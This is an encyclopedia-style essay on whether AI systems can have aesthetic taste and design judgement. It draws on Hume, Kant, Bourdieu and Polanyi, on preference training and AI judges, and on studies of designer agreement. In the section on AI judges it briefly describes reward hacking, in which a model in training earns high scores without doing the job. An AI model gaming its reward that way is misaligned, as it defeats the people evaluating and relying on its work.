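# Aesthetic taste and design judgement in AI systems

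## What taste and design judgement are

Aesthetic taste is the ability to tell better work from worse where form or appearance matters, as in posters, buildings, typefaces and poems. Design judgement is the more practical ability to tell how well a design, including its appearance, serves its purpose and audience within its constraints. Until recently, only people could plausibly have had either. AI systems now produce very many designs, and companies have begun using other AI systems to pick out the good ones. Designers, critics and investors are therefore arguing over whether a machine can have taste, and what it would need to get it. People in this argument use "taste" in several senses, and a made-up case helps to distinguish those senses.

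### Two posters for one festival

Suppose a town asks two designers for a poster for a music festival in its park. One paints the park at night in deep blues, with the festival's name in thin white letters that wind through the branches of a tree. The other sets the name, date and place in heavy black type on yellow, with little else on the sheet. Almost everyone finds the painted poster prettier, but a passer-by across the street can read only the yellow one.

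A preference is what a person likes or chooses, with no claim that the choice is correct. If 70 of 100 passers-by would rather have the painted poster on their kitchen wall, that result describes those 100 people, and the other 30 have not made a mistake. Preferences have many causes. In the essay *Taste for Makers*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002), who later co-founded the start-up investor Y Combinator, notes that a person may like a thing because it is beautiful, because their mother owned one, or because they know it is expensive.

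Taste involves claims that could be false. Someone with taste might see that the painted poster, though pretty, copies a style that festival posters overused years ago, or that the yellow one's designer spaced the letters with unusual care. They must also be able to judge posters unlike any they have seen before, since otherwise they have only memorised a list. They need not be able to explain their judgements. Lemmer-Webber (2026), in *But where does taste come from?*, accepts as reasonable another blogger's definition, on which a person can call something good or bad "without necessarily being able to explain why". The designer Kowalski, in *developing taste*, calls taste a trained instinct that people often mistake for personal preference.

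Some designers use "taste" differently. In Adobe Design's *Taste over haste*, the creative director Orlando Ruiz describes it as having a point of view and committing to it fully. His example is Divine, the deliberately outrageous star of John Waters's films. This is a fair use of the word, but we can't use it to judge which of two works is better, because a designer can commit fully to a bad poster.

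Design judgement needs a brief, which states what a design is for, who it addresses and what it must contain. If the festival wants a poster for shop windows and bus shelters that gives the name, date and place to people who have never heard of the event, the yellow poster is better, even in the eyes of someone who would take the painted one home. If the festival wants a print to sell at a stall inside the park, the painted poster is better, because nobody there needs to read the date from forty metres. The better choice changes with the brief, even though the posters and people's preferences stay the same. *Ending AI Slop* (Castello Branco, 2026) similarly notes that a presentation slide that is excellent for a start-up can be quite wrong for a finance firm.

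Graham's example is a kitchen stove with four burners in a square. The simplest way to arrange the four dials is in a row, but this solves the wrong problem, because the cook has to stop each time and work out which dial belongs to which burner. Good looks can hide this kind of failure, and AI has made them easy to produce. A writer for the web-design magazine A List Apart describes clients who bring AI-generated logos and interfaces to early meetings. The work is polished enough that the clients ask why the firm shouldn't just use it. Polish used to be some evidence that a designer had worked through the problem, but it no longer is.

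Critique identifies faults in a particular work, gives reasons and often proposes changes. For example, a critic might tell a painter that the name vanishes at a distance because its thin strokes cross the branches, and suggest putting it on a plain band of sky. The painter can act on this, whereas a verdict such as "the yellow one is better" gives no reasons or suggestions. A person can reach the right verdict every time and still be unable to offer critique.

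A person can have taste without production skill, the ability to make the thing, and the reverse is also true. An illustrator with superb technique may paint one stale picture after another. *Why We Like Things* (Nguyen, 2026) quotes the music producer Rick Rubin, who says that he has "no technical ability" and that people pay him for his confidence in his own taste. Graham's recipe for great work requires both very exacting taste and the ability to satisfy it.

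Judgement on a real project involves more than choosing between finished things. In *Can AI make an iPhone?*, the newsletter writer benn imagines taking part in Apple's decisions in the mid-2000s and separates three tasks: inventing the phone, recognising it among eighty rival concepts, and then refusing extra buttons that would make the software easier to use. Benn suspects that refusing the buttons was hardest. Picking the yellow poster out of a pair is like recognising the phone. The designer faces the harder task of refusing additions when the festival committee comes back wanting six sponsors' logos and a map.

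### What "acquiring taste" could mean for an AI system

A claim that an AI system has acquired taste may mean only that it predicts what people like. One could test this by showing the system the two posters, asking which one the hundred passers-by will choose, and counting how often it is right over many such pairs. A system could score well by learning that people like night skies and deep blue, without learning what a poster is for. Shops and advertisers would still pay for such a system. Its predictions are always about particular people, so a system that accurately predicts what passers-by will choose may be poor at predicting what art directors will choose.

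Judging competently requires more, namely sound verdicts in new cases and for relevant reasons. Changing the posters or the brief can test for this. A competent judge's verdict on the street brief should change if the letters on the yellow poster become too thin to read from the pavement, but not if the poster gains a narrow grey border. The verdict should flip if the souvenir brief replaces the street brief. A system that picked the yellow poster because yellow posters happened to win in its training data would be right about this pair but would fail if the painted one were printed on yellow paper. Agreement with experts is evidence of competence, but a system can also reach it through shortcuts like this. A competent judge will also sometimes have to disagree with the majority, which a pure predictor of majorities never has reason to do.

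Appreciation is experiencing a work as good, which is different from classifying it correctly. A woman walking home might stop at the painted poster, feel a summer evening in it, and still agree that the yellow one should go up in the bus shelter. The technology writer Siegler treats taste itself as this kind of experience, a gut instinct about how one version made a person feel compared with the others, and contrasts it with an AI going back to its algorithms and data sets. Correct verdicts, however many, could not show that a system appreciates anything, because it could sort the posters correctly without experiencing any of them as good.

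The question "can AI have taste?" may therefore have a different answer on each reading. Success at prediction does not establish competence. A system that feels nothing could still be the best adviser available to a festival committee with no designer, and many people who love posters are bad at guessing what anyone else will like.

### How current systems learn

Most of the systems in the dispute start from a language model. In training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word fragment that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next, and repeats this process a huge number of times. The text includes typography manuals, exhibition reviews and arguments about fonts, so the model learns how people talk about good and bad posters. The literary scholar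 Leif Weatherby told Nguyen that language models therefore already contain judgements of taste, "in a direct and infrastructural way", and that it is a mistake to call taste the last human preserve.

A language model processes pictures through an added component, an image encoder, which typically cuts an image into small squares and turns each into a list of numbers that the model can process alongside words. Developers train the combined system on images paired with text, such as captions or questions with their answers, so that it learns to predict the words that go with a picture. Some developers include images from the start of training, while others add them later. The result in both cases is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Given the two posters, it can describe both and label one as more legible. It is harder to find out whether that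 label is based on the size of the letters or on caption writers' habit of calling anything in heavy black type "legible".

Developers then train the model on human choices. People compare two outputs and pick the better one, which is called a pairwise comparison. Developers use many of these comparisons to train a preference model, which gives higher scores to the options people prefer, and they adjust the main model until its outputs score well. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Fast Company's *The remarkably human task of giving AI ‘good enough’ taste* (2026) illustrates it with ten poets who read pairs of AI-written poems on a screen, rate them and comment, and then asks the reader to imagine hundreds of thousands of poets. Nick Heiner of Surge, a company that runs such work for AI developers, told the magazine that the result depends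 on the taste of the people managing the data as well as that of the experts. Those managers write the instructions, decide whose votes count more, and demote reviewers who do poor work.

A model's taste depends a good deal on whose preferences it is trained on. *Kill the Slop* (Catanzaro, 2026) reports that several teams building generative media products added large amounts of preference data from ordinary users, and that their models then matched that feedback better but scored worse with experts. Catanzaro is an investor recalling conversations, and she gives no figures. Still, the pattern fits the example of the two posters, where training on the seventy people who want the painted one for the kitchen would lead a model to produce more night skies.

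Castello Branco makes a related criticism of the prediction stage. She argues that models produce the most likely output, which is fine for two plus two but bad for design, where the best work is often far from average. This criticism fits the first stage of training better than the last, because training on choices is meant to move a model away from what is merely likely. The direction it moves in depends on who makes the choices, and she says that if developers pool the votes of people with clashing tastes, the output becomes average again.

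An AI judge is a model used to score or compare works. It can be a vision-language model that is given two posters and the brief and asked for a verdict, or a preference model that gives each poster a number. Developers use AI judges to rank outputs and to provide reward in training. Errors do more harm in training because the model being trained may find ways to earn high scores without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. Castello Branco says that a language model does badly when asked whether a new web page is "on brand", and that the task gets easier when someone breaks the brand down into colours, typography, spacing and motion and checks each one. She thinks human judgement of style and creativity is still far better than any AI judge's. Her company sells human judgement, so she has an interest in that conclusion.

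### The dispute in 2026

The idea that taste is a trainable skill is older than these systems. Graham argued in 2002 that if taste were only preference, everyone's would already be perfect and no designer could improve. Yet people who design things for years find that their tastes change and their work gets better. He concluded that their old tastes were worse, and so taste can be wrong. A sceptic could reply that the designer has drifted towards what colleagues admire, and feeling that one has improved does not rule this out (Hume and Kant had already disagreed about what could settle such questions). That objection is harder to apply to a stove, because a cook who lights the wrong burner has had a bad result whatever anyone admires.

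Graham was writing about people. Nguyen recounts that by February 2026 he was posting that taste would matter even more once anyone could make anything, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was calling it "a new core skill". In *Why tech bros are obsessed with "taste"*, Chayka describes Silicon Valley as fixated on the word and hoping that people would still have their personal taste after machines took over making things.

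Castello Branco's company, Taste Labs, is betting that machines can learn this too. It launched publicly in June 2026 with $18.5 million in seed funding and a team of 20, according to AI Engineer's *Taste Labs* (2026), a conference profile. It sells AI developers preference data, experts' written reasoning, scoring rubrics and test environments, beginning with design. The evaluators come from a network in which people vetted for their aesthetic judgement nominate others. Catanzaro, whose firm Amplify Partners co-led the funding round, says that the tools collect "judgment, not preference", and that the first aim is to teach models to avoid clashing colours and boilerplate, with brilliance to come later. That order makes sense if Graham was right that it is easier to see ugliness than to imagine beauty. The weak point is the choice of judges. Catanzaro concedes that there is no clean way to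 tell real judgement from one person's quirks, and a chain of nominations could pass on the quirks of whoever started it.

Benn worries instead that a product built to please will not refuse people anything. A game on the company's website invites visitors to choose among designs and, whatever they choose, displays a message that their taste rocks.

Nguyen, who trained and worked as a designer, accepts more of the likeness between human and machine learning than most critics do. As a teenager she scrolled through thousands of posters, magazine scans and websites, and later teachers and colleagues corrected her work. She says this looks just like pre-training, fine-tuning and RLHF, and asks what then separates her from a model. She answers that selectivity matters more than scale. By her reading of a 2025 copyright settlement, Anthropic's models have taken in at least 482,460 books, but Claude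 Opus 4.8 had written no story she enjoyed more than those of Lydia Davis, who has almost certainly read far fewer. People also develop their taste through things of no obvious use, as she did with 1990s Belgian fashion while designing business software. The comparison with Davis covers only story writing and one reader's enjoyment, so it leaves open whether the model could tell a good Davis story from a weak imitation, which is the question about taste.

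In *LLMs don't have Taste Buds*, Ahmad Moussa (2026), who makes art with code, says that he built up his sense of taste "by doing, making, and simply existing" and can hardly put it into words for himself. He works by following what gives him joy, and AI agents don't suit this well because they need instructions from someone who already has a hunch about the result. Much of what language models produce feels to him like fast food. He leaves open how agents might acquire taste, but doubts that "skill files", written instructions that an agent loads before a task, are the final answer.

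Ben Huffman runs the hiring platform Contra, which sells creative professionals' feedback to AI developers. He told Fast Company that such data improves models but that they will never make anything truly tasteful and new, because "they just don't have a pulse". In the same article, Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge, calls models with taste inevitable and says that one supposedly human trait after another has turned out to be a pattern that models can learn. Chen's point, if it holds, applies to prediction and perhaps to competent judgement. The lack of a pulse bears most directly on appreciation, so Huffman would need a further argument to show that it limits what a model can judge or make.

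## Whether there are right answers about good design

An AI system can have good taste only if some judgements of design are better than others. Otherwise, the most it can learn about the two festival posters is who likes which one.

### Hume's true judges

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume tried to reconcile two convictions. The first is that beauty is a feeling in the person who looks, and a feeling, unlike a belief, can't be wrong, because it doesn't refer to anything outside itself. The second is that some judgements of taste are wrong. Anyone who rated the minor poet John Ogilby as highly as Milton would seem as badly mistaken as someone who thought a molehill was as high as Tenerife. Hume noticed that people call all tastes equal only when the works being compared are close in quality.

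Hume's solution was that works have qualities that naturally please or displease, but most people respond to them poorly, as a man with a fever judges flavours poorly. A true judge has five traits. Delicacy is the ability to notice small qualities in a work and feel pleasure or displeasure at them. Practice is long experience of one kind of work, including looking more than once at the piece being judged. Comparison is familiarity with better and worse examples, without which a person admires the crudest painting for its bright colours. Freedom from prejudice means setting aside friendships, rivalries and local habits to see the work as its intended audience would. Good sense means understanding how the parts fit together and how well the whole serves its purpose. The last two come close to design judgement, since a judge who had them would ask who needs to read the poster before saying which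 one is better. For Hume, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of people with all five traits.

Hume explained delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste wine from a cask. Both say it is good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. The two men's palates would have been just as good if nobody had emptied the cask, but the key gives the people who laughed a reason to believe them.

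Hume thought that general rules could serve as the key in art. To convince a doubter, a critic states a rule, shows it at work in pieces the doubter already admires, and shows that it applies to the piece in dispute. The rules come from observing what has pleased people in many countries and centuries. Homer still pleased readers in Paris and London in Hume's day, two thousand years after he pleased Athens, whereas fashion or authority can make a bad poet popular only for a while. Philosophers now call this the test of time.

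Critics have long objected that the account is circular, because it defines good works as those that good critics approve and good critics as those who approve good works. In the 1960s the philosopher Peter Kivy replied that one can recognise good sense and lack of prejudice without first knowing which works are good. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, agrees but points out that this reply is harder to apply to delicacy, which consists in responding to the qualities that make works better or worse. He thinks the test of time avoids this circularity, because people can identify great works by the lasting and general admiration they receive, draw rules from them, and use those rules to tell who has noticed a real fault. In his example, one disciple's receding hand in Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus* is too large. A visitor who notices this has given some evidence of a more delicate taste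 than a companion who missed it, although the same hand might not be a fault in a cubist picture.

This repair works only if the rules don't themselves come from the critics. Galgut (2012), in *Hume’s Aesthetic Standard*, likens Hume's critics to common-law judges, who make law as well as apply it. Windsor rejects her view that the rules consist largely of critics' verdicts, arguing that critics can't both make the rules and qualify by them. The repair also requires that the test of time reliably separate good works from bad. Caravaggio was out of favour from the mid-seventeenth century until the early twentieth. Robson, in *Aesthetic Testimony and the Test of Time*, adds that works may fail to survive because they were lost or destroyed, or because critics discounted artists for their sex, race or class. He therefore counts survival in a work's favour and draws no conclusion from failure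 to survive. The test hardly applies to a festival poster, which is out of date within weeks.

Windsor also doubts that all people share one set of responses, and suggests separate "worlds" of taste, each with its own standards and qualified critics. A machine could then judge Swiss typography well but psychedelic concert posters very badly.

Two of Hume's five marks of a good critic, practice and comparison, look easy for a system that has processed millions of images. One could test a third, delicacy, by shifting one column of a sound layout slightly, or tightening the spacing of one word, and seeing whether the system finds the change and rates the layout lower. Asking it to rank Milton and Ogilby would prove very little, because its training text already contains the answer, and the same goes for any famous chair or typeface. This makes Hume's standard hard to apply to AI, because the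 cases settled over time are mainly ones a model could have memorised, and a fair test needs new ones.

The need for feeling is a further obstacle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Aesthetics*, Hume thought nobody could have the idea of beauty without having felt the particular pleasure it comes from. A system that feels nothing might detect both the leather and the iron in the wine and still not qualify as one of Hume's judges.

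### Why anyone should defer to the judges

In a 2002 paper subtitled *The Real Problem*, the philosopher Jerrold Levinson asked why, if true judges exist, anyone else should care what they like. Someone who enjoys cheerful posters and is bored by the ones the judges admire seems to lose nothing by ignoring the judges.

*Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* (Riggle, 2013) sets out Levinson's answer, which starts from the idea that a work's value lies in its capacity to give rewarding experiences to people who can fully appreciate it. Works that have stood the test of time show where such experiences can be found, and the judges are the people who can get the most from those works. Their preferences among other works are evidence of which have more to offer, including to people who have not yet learned to enjoy them.

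Kieran (2008), in *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal*, replies that people can rarely know how an improved version of themselves would respond, because character and life history shape what a person gets from art. Riggle (2015), in *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, imagines Oliver, who loves Proust and Radiohead and is lukewarm about Mozart. An ideal critic offers him access to all the aesthetic value in the world, but Oliver fears that the training would make him lose his attachment to the things he loves. Riggle thinks the fear is reasonable. Philosophers also disagree about whether ideal judges would agree with each other. Aesthetics Today's *Hume's Standard of Taste* (2016) quotes Malcolm Budd, who saw no reason why two people with all of Hume's five marks of a true judge should feel the same about a work, and James Shelley, who held that true judges never disagree. Hume himself accepted that tastes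 can blamelessly differ with temperament, age and culture, so that a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty and Horace at forty.

These replies are strongest where people choose for themselves. A festival committee chooses for strangers, and its members can put the yellow poster in the bus shelter while still loving the painted one. They need only a reason to think that the judge knows better than they do what will work on the street. An AI adviser's record on earlier posters could give them that reason, but the adviser would need a different and much better one to tell Oliver what to hang in his bedroom.

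### Kant and Bourdieu

Immanuel Kant read Hume's essay in translation, and in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) he located the conflict within each judgement of taste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* gives his two basic conditions for such a judgement as subjectivity and universality. It rests on the person's own pleasure, but it also claims that everyone ought to agree. Someone who enjoys a sweet wine can say just that it is pleasant to them, while someone who calls a painting beautiful demands that others agree, which is different from predicting that they will. Kant tied this demand to a shared capacity for feeling that he called common sense, and Riggle quotes his description of it as "a merely ideal norm". Votes can't replace this norm, and Robson recalls Kant's remark that even a hundred voices praising a work give no ground for a judgement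 of one's own.

On this view, a model that predicts everybody's preferences perfectly has made no judgement of taste, because it only reports other people's pleasure. Kant's theory is more favourable to machines when they judge design. He distinguished the free beauty of a flower from the beauty of things like buildings, which people judge with an idea of what the thing is for. Ornament that would please elsewhere may therefore be wrong on a church. A system can compare a poster with its brief whether or not it feels anything.

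The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu thought that Kant had described the taste of one educated class as if it were human nature. *Distinction* (1979) draws on surveys of about 1,200 people in France in the 1960s. Asked for their favourite pieces of music, university teachers and artists tended to favour Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*, while manual workers tended to favour *The Blue Danube*. Bourdieu argued that people absorb such tastes at home and at school, experience them as natural, and use them, mostly without meaning to, to recognise people like themselves and look down on others. Hume may have made the same mistake as Kant. He wrote that the coarsest painting would delight "a peasant or Indian", and Windsor notes that Hume's examples of greatness reflect a Western classical education.

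Bourdieu's figures show that taste varies with class, but some verdicts may still be better than others, because practice takes time and money and Hume too would expect wealthier people to have had more of it. Class habit and practised judgement can be told apart when a design has a practical purpose. If art directors admire a pale, sparse poster that passers-by can't read, their admiration reflects their own tastes rather than the poster's quality. An AI developer who gathers verdicts from one social circle risks training a model on that circle's habits and presenting them as quality. Taste Labs, which uses a chain of nominations, could check for this by comparing its model's verdicts with those of panels from other countries and backgrounds.

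### How far people agree

People agree about some kinds of thing much more than others. In *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts of human culture*, Edward Vessel and colleagues (2018) had people rate pictures of faces, landscapes, buildings and artworks, and separated shared taste from individual taste. The raters shared a lot of their taste in faces and natural landscapes, and considerably less in buildings and artworks. Posters and app screens are artefacts too, so we should expect people to differ over them.

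In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) measured how much professional designers differ in their judgements. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write code for mobile app screens from 100 descriptions, producing 400 designs. They then paired versions of the same screen to make 600 pairs. Twenty designers, each with at least a year of professional interface work, judged every pair, making 12,000 comparisons in total. For each pair, the designers saw the description and both screens, and marked one screen as better or much better. They could not call a tie.

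Two designers picked at random chose the same screen 62.4% of the time. Two people tossing coins would match about half the time, and Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The designers disagreed 37.6% of the time, and chance would produce about 50% disagreement, so Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 1 − 0.376/0.5, or about 0.25. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means more disagreement than chance would produce. Klaus Krippendorff advised researchers to look for at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8. When two designers also had to match on how much better the winner was, alpha fell to 0.10.

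An alpha of 0.25 is low, but the judges could still share a real common view. Their 62.4% agreement is slightly higher than it would be if they split fifteen to five on every pair. Even when individual choices are noisy, the combined vote can be stable, and the Spearman–Brown formula estimates how stable. For 20 judges it gives (20 × 0.25) ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.25), or about 0.87, which is roughly the correlation to expect between this panel's vote shares and those of a second panel of 20 similar designers.

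Several things besides taste may have pushed the figure down. Both screens in a pair came from strong models working to the same description, and about three quarters of the choices were the milder "better". The screens were therefore nearly equal in merit, and Hume noted that people most readily call tastes equal in such cases. The designers also judged 600 pairs in about 90 minutes, or nine seconds per pair, and Hume warned of the "flutter or hurry of thought" that spoils a first look. Peng and colleagues noticed some designers changing their minds while deciding, but did not test whether a designer would give the same answer twice. Some of the apparent disagreement between designers could therefore come from individual designers being inconsistent.

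Agreement was highest for forms, at 72%, and lowest for login, camera, media player and terms pages, at 54 to 57%. Thirteen of the designers later explained their choices on 106 pairs that had split eleven to nine or closer, and GPT-5 sorted their 1,378 explanations into themes. The designers mostly cared about the same things, such as readable layout and obvious buttons, but gave them different weights. They differed on whether a screen should be calm with few options or show everything at once, whether to trust pale, neutral colours or see dark ones as more premium, and whether large photographs were warm or distracting.

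Peng and colleagues open their paper with the line "each mind perceives a different beauty", which they attribute to Hume. Hume restricts this view later in his essay, but these designers' disagreement would have been familiar to him. He observed that everyone praises elegance and simplicity until they judge particular works, and he counted a preference for simplicity or ornament among the innocent differences that no standard can settle. A fuller brief might still settle some of the designers' differences. For example, a support page for people with urgent problems should probably show every way to get help.

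The researchers then tested whether a model predicts a designer's choices better after learning from that designer alone. They fine-tuned UIClip, a model that scores screenshots and was already trained on web pages with deliberately added flaws. They also gave general-purpose models eight similar pairs as examples, labelled with either the designer's own earlier choices or the whole group's average. The table gives the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly on screens held back from training.

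| Model | No DesignPref data | All designers' choices | That designer's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| UIClip | 55.1 | 57.5 | 60.2 |
| GPT-5 | 57.7 | 57.6 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.7 | 56.2 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 55.4 | 55.8 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 54.8 | 54.8 | 56.2 |

Every model predicted a designer's choices better with that designer's own data than with pooled data, but only by 0.4 to 2.7 points. UIClip improved even though it learned from 360 of one designer's choices instead of 7,200 from the whole group, but the pooled version was better at predicting the exact strength of a preference (41% against 34%). A randomly chosen colleague would probably have beaten every model in the table, since colleagues match a given designer 62.4% of the time. The pooled models had evidently failed to learn much of what the designers had in common, so their results are weak evidence of how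 useful a well-learned consensus would be. The four general-purpose models date from 2025.

### What anyone can check

Some faults in a design don't depend on taste. Anyone can compare the date on a poster with the date in the brief, look up a spelling, or press a button to see whether it works, and an expert who disagreed would be wrong. Contrast can be checked with a formula from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a widely used standard for readable web pages. The formula adds 0.05 to the brightness of each colour, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, then divides the lighter colour's total by the darker colour's. The guidelines set a minimum ratio of 4.5 for ordinary text, and black on pure yellow scores about 19.6.

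White on navy blue scores about 16, so the painted festival poster passes as well, but nobody across the street can read it because its thin strokes wind through branches. The formula measures only colour. Letter size can also be checked, since a person with normal eyesight needs letters about six centimetres high to read them from forty metres. The surest test is to ask people across the road what date the poster gives.

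Checks like these can confirm a fault in a design, as the key did for the wine, but they have the limits that Windsor finds in Hume's rules. We can know that the hand is too large without knowing how good the Caravaggio is. Rules also have exceptions, such as a band that misspells its name on purpose. A person still has to judge whether the yellow poster looks too much like a warning sign, or whether the painted poster's mood justifies a smaller date. Peng and colleagues found that once two screens were both readable, designers often chose the one that looked more modern or polished. A system that catches every misspelling and faint label may still be no use for choosing between two designs without faults.

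### Three standards for an AI judge

An expert panel is the closest practical equivalent to Hume's joint verdict. A developer collects the experts' choices and counts the AI judge as right when it sides with the majority. The DesignPref figures suggest that a vote of twenty designers is fairly stable, unlike a single designer's choice. The developer should also record the margins, because a system that sides with the minority in an eleven-to-nine vote has hardly made a mistake. Kant would deny that the vote proves anything about beauty, and Bourdieu would ask how the panel's schooling shaped its choices. A firm can ignore both objections if it only wants to predict what art directors will say, but not if it advertises its model as knowing good design.

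A tool that helps someone decorate a flat should be judged by that person's own taste, so it errs only when it wrongly predicts what they like. A tool that only predicts preferences can't warn them that they will be tired of the wallpaper within a few months.

Another test is whether the design does its job. The festival committee could put each poster up in similar streets and later ask people there when the festival is. The result doesn't depend on whether anyone admires the poster, and it can show that the experts are wrong. It should count for more than their opinion on legibility, but the panel is better placed to judge whether the poster's style is stale. Such trials are slow, and ticket sales would be a poor substitute because they also depend on the weather and the headline act. The trials also measure only what the brief asks for, and the brief can be bad. A cancellation page that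 hides the cancel button would do well in a trial if the company that ordered it wanted fewer cancellations.

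## Whether taste has to come from making things

An expert panel or a street trial tests a judge's verdicts, however the judge learned to reach them. Some makers think the learning matters, because they believe only makers become good judges. Aristotle, in *Politics*, already thought it "difficult, if not impossible" for people who do not perform to judge performances well, and took this as a reason to teach children to sing and play. Lemmer-Webber writes that taste in practice "has to come from doing the practice yourself". While practising, people try something they expect to like and find they don't, have a lucky accident, or work around a weakness until the workaround becomes their style.

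Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. Good taste is largely tacit knowledge, which is skill that its holder can use but cannot fully put into words.
2. People gain such knowledge by making things, failing and adjusting.
3. Language models learn from records of finished work.
4. Language models therefore cannot gain good taste.

The conclusion depends on two unstated assumptions, that making things is the only way to gain the knowledge and that the records leave out what makers learn. Most of the disagreement is about these assumptions.

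### Knowing more than one can say

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with skills such as cycling and swimming. A cyclist keeps their balance without being able to say how, and may even believe a wrong theory about it. Polanyi explained this by separating what a person attends to from what they rely on while attending to it. The cyclist attends to the ride and relies on many small movements, and falters if they concentrate on the movements instead. On this account, a designer who sees at once that a poster is badly balanced is relying on small cues of spacing and weight that they could not list.

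An instructor can describe the movements or point at examples, but pupils must discover for themselves how the movements fit together. Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority* quotes Polanyi as saying that an apprentice who watches and imitates a master picks up rules that even the master doesn't explicitly know. If taste is like this, nobody can write it all down in a manual, which supports Moussa's doubts about giving agents written skill files.

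The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, argued in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (1980) that learners acquire such knowledge by starting with abstract rules and depending more on concrete experience as they improve. The stages changed slightly over the years. *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus, 2004) illustrates them with someone learning to drive.

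| Stage | How the learner decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Applies rules to features that anyone can recognise | Changes gear when the speedometer reaches 10 |
| Advanced beginner | Also uses signs learned from examples | Changes up when the engine sounds as if it is racing |
| Competent | Chooses what to treat as important, then works out what to do | Decides that speed matters on a bend, then considers how to slow down |
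| Proficient | Sees what is important, but still works out what to do | Feels that the car is going too fast, then decides whether to brake |
| Expert | Sees both at once | Lifts a foot off the accelerator without deliberating |

The brothers built this model mainly from performers' own descriptions, including interviews with pilots and a sociologist's account of learning to improvise jazz. They also cited an experiment in which 24 people had to work out which envelopes to turn over to check a rule about stamps. Twenty-two succeeded, but only seven solved the same logical problem with arbitrary symbols. Familiarity with post clearly helped, but most participants had probably gained it by sending and receiving letters rather than by making envelopes.

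### Judges who make nothing

In a passage that Classical Wisdom reproduces, Aristotle himself notes that the Spartans reportedly could tell good melodies from bad without learning music, which is awkward for the view that taste has to come from making things. Editors who have never written a novel and curators who don't paint are modern equivalents. Their reputations are imperfect evidence of good taste, because a powerful critic's praise can itself make a work admired, but it would be surprising if all of them judged badly.

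Lemmer-Webber accepts that Rick Rubin and Steve Jobs had strong taste without being practitioners, but replies that both had the power to pick practitioners with exceptional taste to do the work. Someone directing a language model has no such practitioner to rely on, because the model's work tends towards the average. This may explain why Rubin's method would fail with a chatbot, but not how Rubin knew whom to pick, which itself takes taste.

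Polanyi's own examples also count against the assumption that taste requires making things. He says that doctors learn to recognise diseases, and taxonomists to identify insects, only through long practice, at first under a teacher's guidance. He treated this recognition as a skill with the same structure as cycling, but people learn it by practising judgement and having their mistakes corrected, without making the things they judge. The Dreyfus brothers likewise wrote that a chess expert's intuition could come from playing or from "the involved study" of positions. The practice Hume required also consisted mainly of looking.

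Kowalski advises designers to look at great work, analyse why it succeeds, make things of their own and ask for feedback. He tells beginners not to despair when their early work disappoints them, because their disappointment shows that their taste is already good enough to see the faults. If he is right, they developed some taste by looking at design before they had much practice making it. Making things may still improve their taste. A designer who has had to fit six sponsors' logos on a poster knows what another designer gave up to keep a poster clear, and would probably suggest better changes than someone who has only looked at posters.

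The sociologist Harry Collins has studied a related ability, which he calls interactional expertise. *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* defines it as the ability to converse expertly about a skill without being able to practise it, after learning the language among practitioners. According to Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, Collins spent so long among physicists hunting for gravitational waves that he could more or less pass as one. *Experiments with interactional expertise* describes a test in which a judge questions people without knowing which of them is the practitioner. Judges could not distinguish practitioners from people who had thoroughly absorbed the group's language, but they could pick out those who hadn't. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) reports that in one version, judges could not tell colour-blind people from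 people with normal vision by talking to them about colour.

Collins explains these results by arguing that a language depends on the kind of bodies its speakers have, but that an individual can learn it without such a body. This gives some reason to think language models can learn the language of design, since they learn from what practitioners write. But the experiments tested conversation, so passing as a physicist doesn't show that Collins could have chosen the better of two detectors. Similarly, a model could discuss letter spacing as well as a typographer does and still miss a badly spaced word on a poster.

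### Painters and colour metaphors

Ethan Nadler and colleagues tested whether people need experience of colour to understand colour metaphors, such as "green with envy", or can learn them from language alone. Their study, published in *Cognitive Science* in 2025, compared people with different amounts of hands-on experience with colour.

Stanford's *Does AI interpret colors like we do?* (2025) describes the first part. The researchers recruited more than 500 men with normal colour vision and more than 150 colour-blind men, and asked them which of twelve colours best and least matched various terms. Some terms had obvious colours, like "grass" and "blood", but most didn't, including emotions, academic subjects, the numbers one to five and invented words. The researchers put each question to GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, more than 100 times.

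For any given term, around 20 to 40% of the people chose the same colour, compared with about 8% by chance. GPT-3.5's choices were also consistent. People most often matched "math" with blue, and the model did so even more strongly. But for the made-up word "gricker", people most often chose grey, while the model overwhelmingly chose green. For the opposite of "math", people favoured pink and the model purple. The colour-blind men shared more associations with the other men than with GPT-3.5.

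The second part, which included professional painters, bears more directly on making things. Participants interpreted familiar metaphors, such as being "on red alert", and new ones, such as "a very pink party", and explained their reasoning. McNulty (2025) reports in *Can ChatGPT actually “see” red?* that painters were significantly better at interpreting the new metaphors. Their explanations also drew on experience of colour more than anyone else's. GPT-3.5 drew on such experience less than people did, and more often failed to interpret unfamiliar phrases such as "the meeting made him burgundy". *Color Metaphors, Language Models, and Embodied Minds* (Cognitive Science Society) concludes that associations in language may explain much of how colour metaphors are understood, but that hands-on experience enriches what colour words mean.

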